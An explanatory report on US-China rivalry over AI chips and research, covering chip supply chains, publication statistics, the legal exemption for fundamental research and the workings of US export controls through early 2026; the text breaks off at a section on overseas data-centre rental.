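# US-China competition over AI chips and over AI research

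## What are the United States and China competing over?

The United States and China have the world's most advanced artificial intelligence industries, and each government treats the other as its main rival in AI. They compete over AI chips, the processors that do the calculations for AI models, and over AI research, the knowledge of how to build good models. To compete over chips, the US government has used export controls, which are rules that require a government licence to transfer products, software or technical knowledge to a foreign country or person. Research has stayed much more open, and American and Chinese scientists still write papers together and build on each other's results, though both governments have begun to add restrictions. Broadly, the United States is ahead in chips, and China publishes more papers.

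### What AI chips do

An AI model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, plus the rules for combining them with an input. Training finds good values for the parameters. A developer feeds the model trillions of tokens, which are small pieces of text or other data, compares its predictions with the real data, and adjusts the parameters to reduce the error. Running the finished model to answer a request is called inference, and it does not change the parameters.

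Nearly all of this work is multiplication and addition, and most of the calculations don't depend on one another. An ordinary computer processor handles a few tasks at a time, very fast, while an AI chip does many thousands of simple calculations at once. The best-known maker of AI chips is the American company Nvidia. Analysts use its H100 chip, released in 2022, as a standard unit, converting other chips into "H100-equivalents" to add them up.

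A rough calculation shows why training a large AI model takes many chips. A common rule of thumb is that training takes about six operations per parameter for each token. A model that uses a trillion parameters on every token, trained on 20 trillion tokens, would therefore need about 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations. An H100 performs perhaps 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second in practice, so a single chip would take more than 9,000 years, and finishing in 100 days would take about 35,000 chips. Many recent models use only some of their parameters on each token, which reduces the computation needed. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026), an analysis for the research institute Epoch AI, likewise estimates that the most capable models need tens of thousands of chips, compared with a handful a decade ago.

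Answering a request takes far less computing power than training a model, but the requests continue for as long as the model is in use. The model's parameters also have to be stored in memory close to the processor, and a trillion of them, at one byte each, would not fit in the memory of twelve H100s. OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, has around a billion users, and Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* estimates that in 2025 about half of its computing power went to serving them and half to research and training. A company that runs short of computing power has to limit what customers use, raise prices, cut research or train smaller models. According to CNAS's *American AI Companies Can't Get Enough Chips* (2026), a report from a Washington think tank, American companies already face those choices.

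### How an AI chip gets made

No country makes an AI chip alone. The work passes through several industries, most of them in the hands of one to three companies.

Chip production starts with design. Nvidia designs chips and pays other companies to manufacture them. According to Stanford HAI's annual statistical survey, the *AI Index Report 2026*, Nvidia's products supply over 60% of the world's AI computing capacity, and Google and Amazon, which design chips for their own data centres, supply much of the rest. Huawei, the leading Chinese designer, has a small but growing share. Its flagship for 2026, the Ascend 950, has half the computing speed of Nvidia's H100 and about a seventh that of Nvidia's current B300, by Somala and Bye's figures.

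Designers use specialised software to lay out the billions of transistors on a chip. The American companies Synopsys and Cadence dominate the market for this software, along with Siemens EDA, the US-based arm of a German group. Chinese suppliers such as Empyrean sell alternatives, mostly for less advanced chips.

Next, a factory prints the design onto discs of silicon called wafers. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, dominates this step. It makes roughly 90% of the world's most advanced chips, as CNAS reports, and virtually every leading AI chip, including those of Nvidia and its American rival AMD. The United States has only recently gained a small part of this capacity, through a TSMC factory in Arizona. China's main manufacturer, SMIC, makes Huawei's chips but can't pack transistors as densely as TSMC, and denser transistors mean more computing power from the same area of silicon.

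SMIC's difficulty comes largely from the equipment. Lithography machines use light to draw circuit patterns on a wafer, and the densest chips require extreme ultraviolet light. Only ASML, a Dutch company, sells machines that produce it, and export controls keep them out of China, so Chinese factories use an older type. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a project in Shenzhen had completed a prototype extreme ultraviolet machine, with working chips expected between 2028 and 2030. Somala and Bye think the Chinese effort will probably succeed only after 2030.

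AI chips use high-bandwidth memory, which stacks memory dies to move data quickly enough to keep the processor busy. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make nearly all of it. It is expensive to produce, taking three to four times as many wafers per gigabyte as ordinary memory. CXMT, China's main maker of working memory, was late to start on high-bandwidth memory.

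Packaging then joins the memory stacks and the logic dies, which do the calculating, on a single base. TSMC dominates this step too, with a technique called CoWoS that nearly every major AI chip uses. China has large packaging companies, such as JCET, and Huawei hopes that packaging can make up for weaker fabrication. It plans to stack logic dies vertically to fit more transistors into the same area. But that technique won't reach Huawei's Ascend chips until 2030, and Nvidia reportedly plans to stack its own, better dies in 2028.

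The finished chips go into data centres, buildings that supply them with power, cooling and fast connections to each other. Stanford HAI counts 5,427 data centres in the United States and 449 in China, regardless of size. China's clearest strength at this step is its electricity supply. Yew and Wen (2026), in *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage*, point to the country's vast build-out of electricity generation, which could help it narrow the gap. The value of that electricity depends on whether companies have enough chips to use it. CNAS found that power was the most common limit on American AI companies in 2024 and 2025, but that in 2026 the tightest limit was shifting to chips. China is shorter of chips than the United States is, so for now it cannot use much of its advantage in electricity. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s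 compute gap*, estimate that Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest AI data centres, has about 7% of the computing power of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest.

### What AI research consists of

Research has no supply chain of this kind and is harder to locate. Researchers publish some of their new methods in papers, often with code, and anyone can use them. Google published the transformer, the design behind almost all of today's language models, in an open paper in 2017, and a student in Beijing could read it as soon as one in California.

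A growing share of AI research is never published. Building a strong model also takes know-how about selecting data, keeping a long training run stable and avoiding experiments that have already failed, and companies have commercial reasons to keep this to themselves. Stanford HAI examined 95 notable models from 2025, which Epoch AI selected by criteria such as performance and historical importance, and found that developers had released 80 of them without the training code. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose even the number of parameters or the training time for several of the largest models. Companies built more than 90% of the notable models that year, but they produced only six of the hundred most-cited AI papers of 2024, down from 19 in 2022.

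A trained model is itself a product of research, and whoever has its parameters can run it without knowing how its developers found them. Some companies publish open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, run and modify. For 45 of the 95 notable models, developers instead kept the parameters on their own servers and let customers send requests over the internet.

Finally, the two countries compete over trained researchers, who have skills that nobody has written down. KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise politics* cites a Paulson Institute study in which 38% of the top AI researchers at American organisations in 2022 had graduated from Chinese universities. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that the United States still keeps most of its top researchers, but it also found some signs, in limited data, that more of China's talented researchers now stay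 in China.

The main American research universities include Stanford, Carnegie Mellon, MIT and Berkeley. The frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable models, include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security writes and enforces export controls, while the Pentagon and the National Science Foundation pay for much university research and can attach conditions to the money. China's counterparts are universities such as Tsinghua, Peking and Zhejiang, the state-run Chinese Academy of Sciences, and companies including Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and ByteDance. Its Ministry of Commerce runs China's own export controls, and its science ministry helps set research policy. The Chinese state also does more of the research directly than the US government does. By Stanford HAI's count, government institutions produced about a quarter of China's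 AI papers in 2024, while industry produced about a quarter of those in the United States. Some companies, such as Google and Huawei, compete in both chips and research because they design chips, train models and publish papers.

### Who is ahead

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that at the end of 2025 five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned over 70% of the world's AI compute, while all Chinese companies together owned just over 5%. The estimate covers the leading AI chips sold in recent years. It excludes chips smuggled into China and chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, so it somewhat understates the compute available to Chinese companies.

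China publishes more than twice as much AI research as the United States, though the exact size of its lead depends on how publications are counted. *Trajectories and Comparative Analysis of Global Countries Dominating AI Publications, 2000-2025* (Hung, 2025) splits the credit for papers with authors in several countries. It puts mainland China's share of the world's AI publications at 35.9% in 2025, up from 4.9% in 2000, and the American share at 12.0%, down from 27.6%. Stanford HAI uses the same database but gives much lower shares for 2024, 17.8% for China and 7.3% for the United States. Most of the difference comes from papers for which the database lists no institution, which made up 39% of Stanford HAI's total and are excluded from Hung's shares. Without them, Stanford HAI's figures would be about 29% and 12%.

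Totals like these include much minor work, so many people look at the leading conferences, where reviewers reject most papers. The largest is NeurIPS, an annual machine-learning meeting that dates back to 1987 (NeurIPS, 2025). For 2025, it accepted 5,290 of 21,575 submissions, about one in four. Praas, Balland and colleagues (2025), of the data project AI World, analysed all the accepted papers and found that China had become the largest contributor. KrASIA, citing AI World data, ranks Tsinghua University first among institutions, Google second and Peking University third. China's lead does not seem limited to NeurIPS. The Star's *‘Basically a Chinese racket’* (May 2026) reported a count for another AI conference in which the American share was about 32%, while mainland China and Hong Kong together had more than half.

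The number of papers a country publishes doesn't show how good they are. Quality is usually estimated by citations, the number of times later papers refer to a given one, and which country leads depends on how highly cited a paper must be to count. Hung called a paper high-impact if it was in the top quarter by citations per year. Among the countries Hung compared, China had about 48% of the high-impact papers but only 38% of all papers. Among the hundred most-cited papers of each year, however, Stanford HAI found that the United States still led China by 46 to 41 in 2024, though its lead had shrunk from 64 to 33 in 2021. (A paper with authors in both countries counts once for each.) Hung also warns that citations reflect the size and habits of a research community as well as the merit of its work, since a large community whose members mostly cite one another will score well whether or not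 the work is good.

Paper counts also go by the author's workplace, so a paper by a Chinese graduate employed at Stanford adds to the American total. They also miss the research that frontier labs keep secret, probably more of it American than Chinese, since the most secretive of the big developers are American. Model releases give some idea of this unpublished work. American organisations released 50 notable models in 2025 and Chinese ones 30, and Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* puts China's best models several months or more behind the American frontier.

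## Why are chips restricted while most research is left open?

There are three main explanations. Chips are physical goods that a government can keep from a rival, while anyone can copy a published method. American law exempts most university research from export controls. American universities and many American scientists also think the country gains from open research. The first explanation is probably the most important, but it covers only published research, and companies now keep much of their best research secret.

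### Withholding a chip and withholding an idea

Economists call a good rival if one person's use of it leaves less for others, and excludable if its owner can stop others from using it. An AI chip is both, because an H100 that is training one model can't train another at the same time, and whoever holds the chip can keep others from using it. Any number of laboratories can use a published training method at once, and nobody can recall it after it has been downloaded, so it is neither rival nor excludable.

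An export control can work only if people can be prevented from getting the good (excludability). Its drawbacks depend partly on whether one person's use of the good leaves less for others (rivalry). When chips are scarce, as CNAS found they were for American companies in 2026, a chip that doesn't go to China may go to an American buyer instead. Research papers can be shared without running out, so keeping one from a Chinese reader doesn't make more papers available to Americans.

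*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) develops this argument in detail. It rates each ingredient of AI on four properties to determine which ones a government could realistically regulate, for export control or any other purpose.

| | Compute | Algorithms | Researchers | Trained models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to detect | High | Low | Medium | Low |
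| Easy to keep from others | High | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Easy to measure | High | Medium | Low | Low |
| Few suppliers | High | Medium | Medium | High |

Chips are easier to restrict than algorithms, partly because officials can count them and look up their speed. Large clusters also need large buildings and power connections. A cluster of 20,000 H100s draws more than 25 megawatts even before cooling. Algorithms are harder to restrict because of what Sastry and colleagues call the "copy problem": once an algorithm is published, copying it costs almost nothing and removing the original changes little. Their example is RSA, an encryption method that the US government tried and failed to restrict in the 1970s.

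Having few suppliers also gives a government somewhere to apply pressure. In *Weaponized Interdependence*, Farrell and Newman (2019) studied how states use the international networks that businesses build. These networks tend to concentrate around a few hubs because newcomers join where most others already are and large intermediaries are more efficient. A state with legal authority over a hub can watch what passes through it (the "panopticon effect") and cut a rival off from it (the "chokepoint effect"). To do either, it needs domestic laws and agencies that let it give the orders.

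Their main cases are financial messaging and the internet. With its allies' agreement, the United States could both monitor and cut off users of SWIFT, the service banks use to arrange international transfers. It could also obtain information from American internet companies, but it lacked the domestic institutions to order them to cut off other countries.

Farrell and Newman wrote before the main chip controls and discuss supply chains only in passing, but their theory fits AI chips well. Nvidia, TSMC and ASML are hubs that a Chinese company can't easily replace. Only Nvidia is American, so the US government also needs the cooperation of other governments, or rules that reach foreign companies. The theory fits published research badly because it excludes markets that have many suppliers and need no shared infrastructure, and many universities and companies around the world publish AI papers.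 Research does have some hubs, such as the NeurIPS conference, but a conference that turned Chinese scientists away couldn't stop them from reading its papers.

In practice chips are harder to control than this suggests, because a crate of chips is easier to hide than a data centre. A commentator's blog post, *Trump Administration Weakens "Aggressive" Export Controls and Threatens National Security*, reports that at least $1 billion worth of Nvidia chips reached China illegally, mostly in ready-made server racks that sold for 50% more than in the United States. If each chip cost around $50,000 including its share of the rack, that would be 20,000 chips. A company that owned them all could finish the training run calculated in the previous section in about six months. So the smuggling is large enough to matter, although the markup suggests that the controls still make chips scarce. Sastry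 and colleagues concede that an operator could also hide a data centre underground or inside another industrial site, and that finding it wouldn't reveal which models it runs.

The argument about research has a bigger gap, because research can be freely copied only once it is published. Until then a company can keep a method secret, and Sastry and colleagues expected the leading developers to become more secretive, as OpenAI had already done between GPT-2 and GPT-4. A government can at least try to control an unpublished method, though it is harder to guard than a warehouse of chips because an employee can remember it and a hacker can copy it.

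The US government did try to restrict exports of model parameters, which are as easy to copy as a paper. ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow* explains that in January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued a rule requiring a licence to export the parameters of any model trained with at least 10²⁶ operations. The example run in the previous section would just have met this threshold. The rule exempted open-weight models. According to Perkins Coie's *BIS publishes bold new artificial intelligence diffusion framework*, it also exempted closed models trained with less computation than would be needed to match the best open-weight model, so the threshold would have risen as open models improved. Officials were therefore willing to control easily copied information, but only while it was secret.

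In May 2025, before companies had to comply with the AI Diffusion Rule, the Trump administration told officials not to enforce it, according to Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance*. Pillsbury, another law firm, has since advised exporters that the rule remains legally in effect.

A government that can block chip sales may still choose to allow them. CNAS's *Unpacking the H200 Export Policy* (2026) describes Washington's decision in January 2026 to allow sales of Nvidia's H200 to China in exchange for a quarter of the revenue. The physical argument can explain why controls on chips are feasible and controls on published papers mostly aren't, but we have to look at the government's laws and interests to explain what it chooses.

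### The legal exemption for research

The American exemption for research dates from the Cold War. Physics Today's *Ensuring that fundamental research remains unrestricted* recounts that Washington had debated restraints on scientific communication since 1976 because officials feared that the Soviet bloc was acquiring American technology for its armed forces. In 1982 a National Academy of Sciences panel under Dale Corson, a former president of Cornell University, concluded that a significant amount of technology had reached the Soviet Union, but little of it through universities and open scientific communication. University presidents argued that the government should classify whatever it really needed to protect, according to LSU Health Sciences Center.

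President Reagan made openness the default for fundamental research in National Security Decision Directive 189, the White House's *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information* (1985). Under the directive, "to the maximum extent possible, the products of fundamental research remain unrestricted". Fundamental research means basic and applied research whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share, which excludes proprietary research and industrial development. An agency that thinks national security requires secrecy has to classify the work, and should decide this before it awards the money.

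The directive covers only federally funded research at universities, colleges and laboratories, and it allows other restrictions where a statute provides for them. *Continuing debate over science and secrecy*, an article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, warned that the directive and its cover memorandum contained a loophole for the administration. Later administrations have kept the directive. Condoleezza Rice confirmed it for the George W. Bush administration in a 2001 letter (*Condoleezza Rice Letter on NSDD-189*), and *Fundamental Research, National Security, and the Quiet Shift Facing Universities* (2026), by the law firm Mayer Brown, describes it as still current but under pressure.

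A directive only instructs the government's own agencies. Companies and universities must follow the Export Administration Regulations, which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) enforces. These contain the fundamental research exclusion, in a section headed *"Technology" or "software" that arises during, or results from, fundamental research*. The regulations don't apply to knowledge or software that comes out of fundamental research and that the researchers intend to publish. The exclusion applies regardless of who paid for the research, so a company's scientists can use it too. Researchers lose the exclusion if they accept limits on publication, other than short reviews to protect a patent or a sponsor's confidential information.

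The regulations also exclude information that is already public, and they define "published" broadly. In the 2018 edition of the Code of Federal Regulations, the definition includes drafts that researchers send to foreign co-authors, journal reviewers or the organisers of open conferences. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Deemed Exports FAQs*, research intended for publication needs no licence even if nobody accepts it. The exclusion covers only technology and software, so it does not apply to chips.

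If someone shares secret, controlled technology with a foreign national inside the United States, the law treats this as an export to that person's home country, called a deemed export. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Export* section applies this rule to technical knowledge and source code (the version of a program that people write and read), but not to object code (the version that a machine runs). Releases to American citizens and permanent residents are exempt. If a person has several foreign nationalities, the most recent one generally counts, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Deemed exports* guidance.

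### One training method, three outcomes

Suppose an American company finds a way to keep very long training runs stable, and its engineers write a description and some code. If they submit the work to a conference and intend to publish the code with it, they need no export licence. They can send drafts to a co-author in Beijing, even if the co-author's university is on the Entity List, the Bureau of Industry and Security's list of foreign organisations that may not receive specified American goods or technology without a licence. The bureau's *Entity List FAQs* (2016), last updated in November 2025, confirm that joint work with such a university is outside the list's rules as long as it remains fundamental research. The exclusion doesn't cover what goes into the project, so the company may need a licence to give its partners controlled data.

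Now suppose that the company keeps the method secret and explains it to a Chinese engineer in its California office. The regulations apply as soon as the company decides not to publish. The explanation isn't an export if the engineer is a permanent resident, but it may be a deemed export to China if the engineer has a temporary work visa. Even then, the company needs a licence only if the regulations control that kind of technology for China, or if the engineer's employer or intended use is a problem. A general training method is probably not on the control list, so the company could probably go ahead. Axios' *Trump administration's proposed export controls could hinder tech research* (2018) reported that the government was considering AI for new controls. If the government had listed AI broadly, the company would have needed a licence.

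According to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an engineer who still works for a listed Chinese university is subject to the same restrictions as the university. A student there is not, because BIS doesn't consider students an integral part of the institution, though it expects companies to check more carefully in such cases.

Finally, suppose that the company emails the secret code to Huawei, which has been on the Entity List since May 2019. For Huawei the licence requirement extends to every item that the regulations cover, and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Huawei Entity List Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* set out a presumption of denial. "Every item" includes ordinary goods and code that aren't on the control list, as the Bureau of Industry and Security's *What is the Entity List?* makes clear. The company would almost certainly not get a licence. But if it posted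 the same code on a public website, the code would no longer be subject to the regulations, and Huawei could download it like anyone else. (An American engineer who then helped a Chinese company train a model with it could still need a licence for the help, under a policy statement from the Bureau of Industry and Security.)

In this example, whether the method is restricted depends far more on its publication than on what it can do. That is odd if the purpose is to limit China's AI abilities, since an important published method would help Chinese developers more than a trivial secret one. It makes more sense given how easily published research can be copied, because a licence requirement for something already on the internet would mostly burden people who obey it.

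The law could change, though. A president could withdraw the directive, and BIS could narrow the exclusion. The regulations already control some published encryption software, so publishing something doesn't always exempt it. A general ban on publishing AI methods would probably conflict with the constitutional protection of speech, but the government has more freedom to limit joint projects or attach conditions to grants. The exemption has lasted for four decades partly because influential people wanted to keep it.

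### Who gains from open research

Scientists "fought hard for this policy" in the 1980s, according to Physics Today, and universities still defend it. The Association of American Universities' *Actions Taken to Address Foreign Security Threats*, updated in February 2026, lists the security measures universities already take and urges Congress not to add unnecessary or counterproductive ones. Universities have a stake in this because they depend on foreign students and partners.

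The US government sometimes reasons in a similar way. After Huawei was added to the Entity List, American companies had to work out what they could tell it in international standards bodies. The restriction threatened to harm the United States more than Huawei. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2020) allowed companies to share some less sensitive technology in those bodies without a licence, because it wanted Americans to keep participating and leading there.

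*China and the U.S. produce more impactful AI research when collaborating together* (AlShebli, Memon and colleagues, 2024) provides the best evidence that collaboration between the two countries benefits AI research. It covers about 5.4 million AI papers and 363,000 AI scientists from 2000 to 2021. The researchers assigned each paper to the country of its last author, who usually heads the laboratory, and measured its impact by citations in the first two years. They then compared papers with and without a co-author in the other country, matching them by year, team size and the last author's institution.

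Throughout the period, Chinese-led papers with American co-authors received more citations than similar Chinese-led papers without them. For American-led papers, having a Chinese co-author made no difference in the first decade, but in the last five years papers with one received significantly more citations. The advantage was greater in AI than in any of the seven other fields of computer science that AlShebli and colleagues checked.

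Selection could explain some of this, because scientists don't choose foreign partners at random and may save their most promising projects for them. Matching by institution avoids comparing a paper from Stanford with one from a much weaker university, but researchers within Stanford also differ. AlShebli and colleagues therefore also compared papers with the same last author, and the advantage remained. This means the advantage isn't just a result of better laboratory heads collaborating more, though the same head may still put a better student or a better idea on the joint project.

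Joint papers might also be cited more because they have authors in both countries, and so two groups of colleagues who are likely to notice and cite them. AlShebli and colleagues found the same broad pattern when they excluded citations from the lead author's own country. But for an American-led paper, this still counts citations from China, where the Chinese co-author is best known. As Chinese researchers published more, their citations could have raised the count for joint papers even if the research was no better. Joint papers also appeared at a higher rate at the top five AI conferences, which is harder to explain this way because reviewers there don't see the authors' names. However, that comparison was made without the matching.

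Collaboration probably improves some papers, but the size of the benefit is unclear. The data end before ChatGPT's release and leave out research that companies don't publish. AlShebli and colleagues suggest that the United States may have more to lose from a break, because its highest-impact partnerships were with China, while China's partnerships with several other countries, including the United Kingdom and South Korea, had more impact than those with the United States. They call this analysis exploratory, and the same doubts about selection apply to it.

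The main argument against openness is that the two countries may not gain equally from joint papers, even if both gain. A government that cares about its lead can reasonably reject a mutually beneficial exchange if the follower benefits more. For most of the past 25 years the United States had more to teach. Chinese scientists could read American papers, study in American laboratories and learn the practical skills that papers leave out. Over the same years China overtook the United States in AI publications. The Corson panel's reassuring finding was about the Soviet Union, and even the White House directive that cited it warned that a bigger problem might develop as universities, industry and government worked more closely together.

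In reports that Mayer Brown cites, the House Select Committee on China argues more specifically that joint institutes, recruitment programmes and university partnerships can pass American-funded research to China's armed forces. The committee's investigators examined one Stanford professor who also held a post at a Chinese research centre on the Entity List. Of about 58 papers that acknowledged support from the US Department of Energy, 31 were joint work with that centre. The case concerns high-pressure science and doesn't show how much American research contributed to Chinese AI.

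Openness plausibly helped China more than the United States while China was far behind. It is much less certain that openness was the main reason China caught up, since China also trained a very large number of scientists and spent heavily on its own research. American researchers have more to learn from China now than in 2000, so the benefits are probably more even than they were.

It is also unclear what research the United States could have restricted. To keep a published method from China, it would have had to keep the method from everyone, including most American researchers. Shared projects and practical training are easier to limit, and recent restrictions have focused on them. In July 2026 the Pentagon added Fudan and Shanghai Jiao Tong universities to its research blacklist (Frontado, 2026, *Pentagon expands blacklist to include China’s top civilian universities*). That month the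 National Science Foundation announced that it would bar the researchers it funds from working with organisations on US restricted-party lists (Hsiao, 2026, *US-funded researchers barred from working with blacklisted Chinese entities from 2027*).

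## How do the US chip controls work?

Anyone who wants to send a powerful AI chip to China needs a licence from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), even if a factory in Taiwan made the chip. Related rules cover the machines and memory that Chinese companies need to make their own AI chips, and the help that Americans may give them. BIS introduced this system in October 2022 and has changed it every year since. Some changes closed loopholes that companies had been using, and others let sales resume.

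### Which chips need a licence

BIS rates a chip by its total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = operations per second (in trillions) × bit length

The bit length is the number of binary digits in each number the chip works on. Most AI chips do about twice as many operations per second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit numbers, so the score is about the same at either length. If the scores differ, the highest one counts. Each multiplication or addition counts as one operation, and the speed used is the chip's theoretical peak. Nvidia's brochures often list speeds twice as high, which the chip can reach only by skipping half of the calculations. BIS doesn't use those higher speeds.

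The main threshold is a total processing performance (TPP) of 4,800. Nvidia's H100 and later H200 are well above it, while the H20, which Nvidia designed for the Chinese market, is below it.

| | Trillions of 16-bit operations per second | TPP | Memory bandwidth (terabytes per second) |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 989 | 989 × 16 = 15,824 | 3.35 |
| H200 | 989 | 989 × 16 = 15,824 | 4.8 |
| H20 | 148 | 148 × 16 = 2,368 | 4.0 |

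With only this threshold, a company could sell two small chips in place of one large one. BIS therefore also looks at performance density, which is the TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. A data-centre chip with a TPP of just 1,600 is over the limit if its density is 5.92 or more. Exporters must at least notify BIS about chips in a lower tier, which starts at a TPP of 2,400 with a density of 1.6, or a TPP of 1,600 with a density of 3.2. The H20's area is about 814 square millimetres, so its density is about 2.9. It misses the lower tier by 32 points of TPP on the first test and by 0.3 in density on the second, probably by design.

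TPP measures only calculation. Its most important omission is memory bandwidth, the speed at which a chip can read its own memory. To produce each token of an answer, a chip has to read the model's parameters from memory. If a model with 70 billion parameters of one byte each runs on one chip for one user, the H100 can read all 70 gigabytes about 48 times a second and the H20 about 57 times. The H20 can therefore answer faster, even though its TPP is 85% lower. The H100 has the advantage when serving many users at once, because each read then supports many calculations, and it is far better for training. But a chip with a low TPP can still be good at inference. TPP also ignores how fast chips exchange data with one another and how good their software is.

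### How the rules reach beyond the United States

Most of Nvidia's chips are made in TSMC's factories in Taiwan, so a control on goods leaving American ports would not cover them. BIS controls them through the foreign direct product rule. Under this rule, a foreign-made chip falls under American export law if its makers used certain American technology or software, or if essential equipment in the factory is a product of that technology. In practice, the rule covers almost every advanced AI chip, because designers depend on American software and factories depend on American machines.

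The buyer's nationality matters as well as its location. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* describes a worldwide licence requirement, dating from late 2023, for sales to companies headquartered in Macau or in any country under an American arms embargo, including China. A Singapore company with a Chinese parent counts as Chinese under this rule, so Nvidia needs a licence to deliver H100s to the company's data centre in Malaysia.

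Some exporters doubted for a time whether this requirement still applied, because the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 had moved it to another part of the regulations and BIS then announced that it wouldn't enforce that rule (Holland & Knight, 2026). BIS settled the question in guidance issued on 31 May 2026. According to Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits*, the requirement had remained fully in force.

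A chip factory has a different problem, because it may not know what it is making. A customer sends a design, and the factory can't easily tell whether the result will go into a phone or an AI server. In late 2024 analysts found a TSMC die inside a Huawei AI chip, four years after TSMC had stopped supplying Huawei. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) responded by reversing the burden of proof. A factory must now presume that any advanced logic chip is an AI chip above the threshold. It can overcome the presumption if the designer is one that BIS has approved or authorised, or if the factory or an approved packaging company attests that the chip has fewer than 30 billion transistors. (An H100 has 80 billion.)

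### Equipment, memory and American workers

The Bureau of Industry and Security's October 2022 rules covered certain manufacturing equipment as well as finished chips, because China could otherwise buy the machines and make its own chips. The bureau's *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023) revised the equipment controls a year later. Some machines need a licence because of what they can do, while others need one only if the seller knows that they are going to a Chinese factory that makes advanced chips.

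In December 2024 BIS extended the controls to high-bandwidth memory. BIS based the limit on how much data a stack can move per second per square millimetre of its area, and set it low enough to cover every type then in production. Memory was a good target because nearly all of it came from outside China, while Huawei could already get processor dies from SMIC. Covington's *U.S. Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024) lists eight new entries on the control list for memory, equipment and related software and technology.

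The same package added two foreign direct product rules, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules*. One covers foreign-made chip equipment bound for China, and the other covers goods for certain Chinese chipmakers on the Entity List. BIS exempted equipment from the Netherlands and Japan, which have their own controls. Squire Patton Boggs says the aims are to delay China's development of advanced AI and to impair its domestic chip industry. The second aim is broader than the military purpose BIS emphasised in 2022.

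The controls on people apply even where no American product is involved. Since October 2022 a "US person" has needed a licence to support the production of advanced chips at a factory in China. The term covers citizens and permanent residents anywhere in the world, companies organised under American law, and anyone in the United States. An American engineer who services a Japanese machine in a Chinese factory can therefore break the law without exporting anything. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that within days of the rule American equipment suppliers were pulling staff out of Yangtze Memory, China's leading maker of flash memory.

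### From October 2022 to the H200

Under the first version of the chip control, a chip needed a licence if it reached 4,800 on the performance measure and could also exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. Nvidia slowed the connections on its A100 and H100 to 400 gigabytes per second and legally sold the modified chips in China as the A800 and H800. They did AI calculations as fast as the originals.

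In October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) dropped the condition about connections, which brought the A800 and H800 under control, and added the density test and the headquarters requirement. BIS said the 2022 and 2023 rules were both meant to limit China's ability to buy advanced computing chips and to manufacture chips "critical for military advantage". Nvidia responded to the new thresholds with the H20.

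The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 was much more ambitious. It required a licence for AI chips sent almost anywhere in the world, with exceptions for close allies and approved data-centre operators, as Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025) explains. Most other countries received an allocation, normally 790 million TPP through 2027, or about 50,000 H100s. The rule was meant to stop China from obtaining through third countries the chips it couldn't buy directly, and to keep the most powerful AI systems in the United States and allied countries.

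Industry and several American partners objected to the rule. The Trump administration suspended enforcement in May 2025, saying the rule would burden American companies and damage relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-class status. Its text stayed in the regulations for another year and a half.

US policy on Nvidia's H20 chip changed quickly in 2025 without any new published rule. In April the government told Nvidia by letter that it now needed a licence to export the H20, or any other chip that matched its memory bandwidth or connection speed, to China. Nvidia told investors that the government's stated concern was the chip's possible use in a Chinese supercomputer. In July Nvidia said the government had assured it that licences would be granted. In August President Trump confirmed an arrangement for Nvidia to pay the government 15% of its H20 revenue from China. The chip's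 performance hadn't changed in those four months, so the reversal must have come from a different view of trade, or of what selling to China would achieve.

In January 2026 the administration went further and made it easier to get a licence to export the H200 to China, a chip with more than six times the H20's TPP. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review, though exporters still need a licence. To qualify for this review, a chip must have a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6.5 terabytes per second, which admits the H200 but excludes Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips.

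Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* lists conditions the exporter must also meet, including certification that American buyers have enough supply, testing by a third party in the United States, and checks on customers and on remote use. Shipments of a chip to China may not exceed half the volume sold to American customers. Because of the testing requirement, the chips have to enter the United States on their way from Taiwan to China, and the government collects its quarter of the revenue through a 25% import tariff. When Trump announced the policy, he cited American jobs, manufacturing and revenue for taxpayers as its benefits.

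### The November 2026 rule on overseas data centres

These rules didn't stop Chinese companies from renting chips. BIS said in a 2009 opinion, which it reaffirmed in 2014, that providing computing power over a network isn't an export, because no chip or software changes hands. As the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), a data centre in Malaysia could therefore legally rent a Chinese customer chips that would have needed a licence to ship to China.

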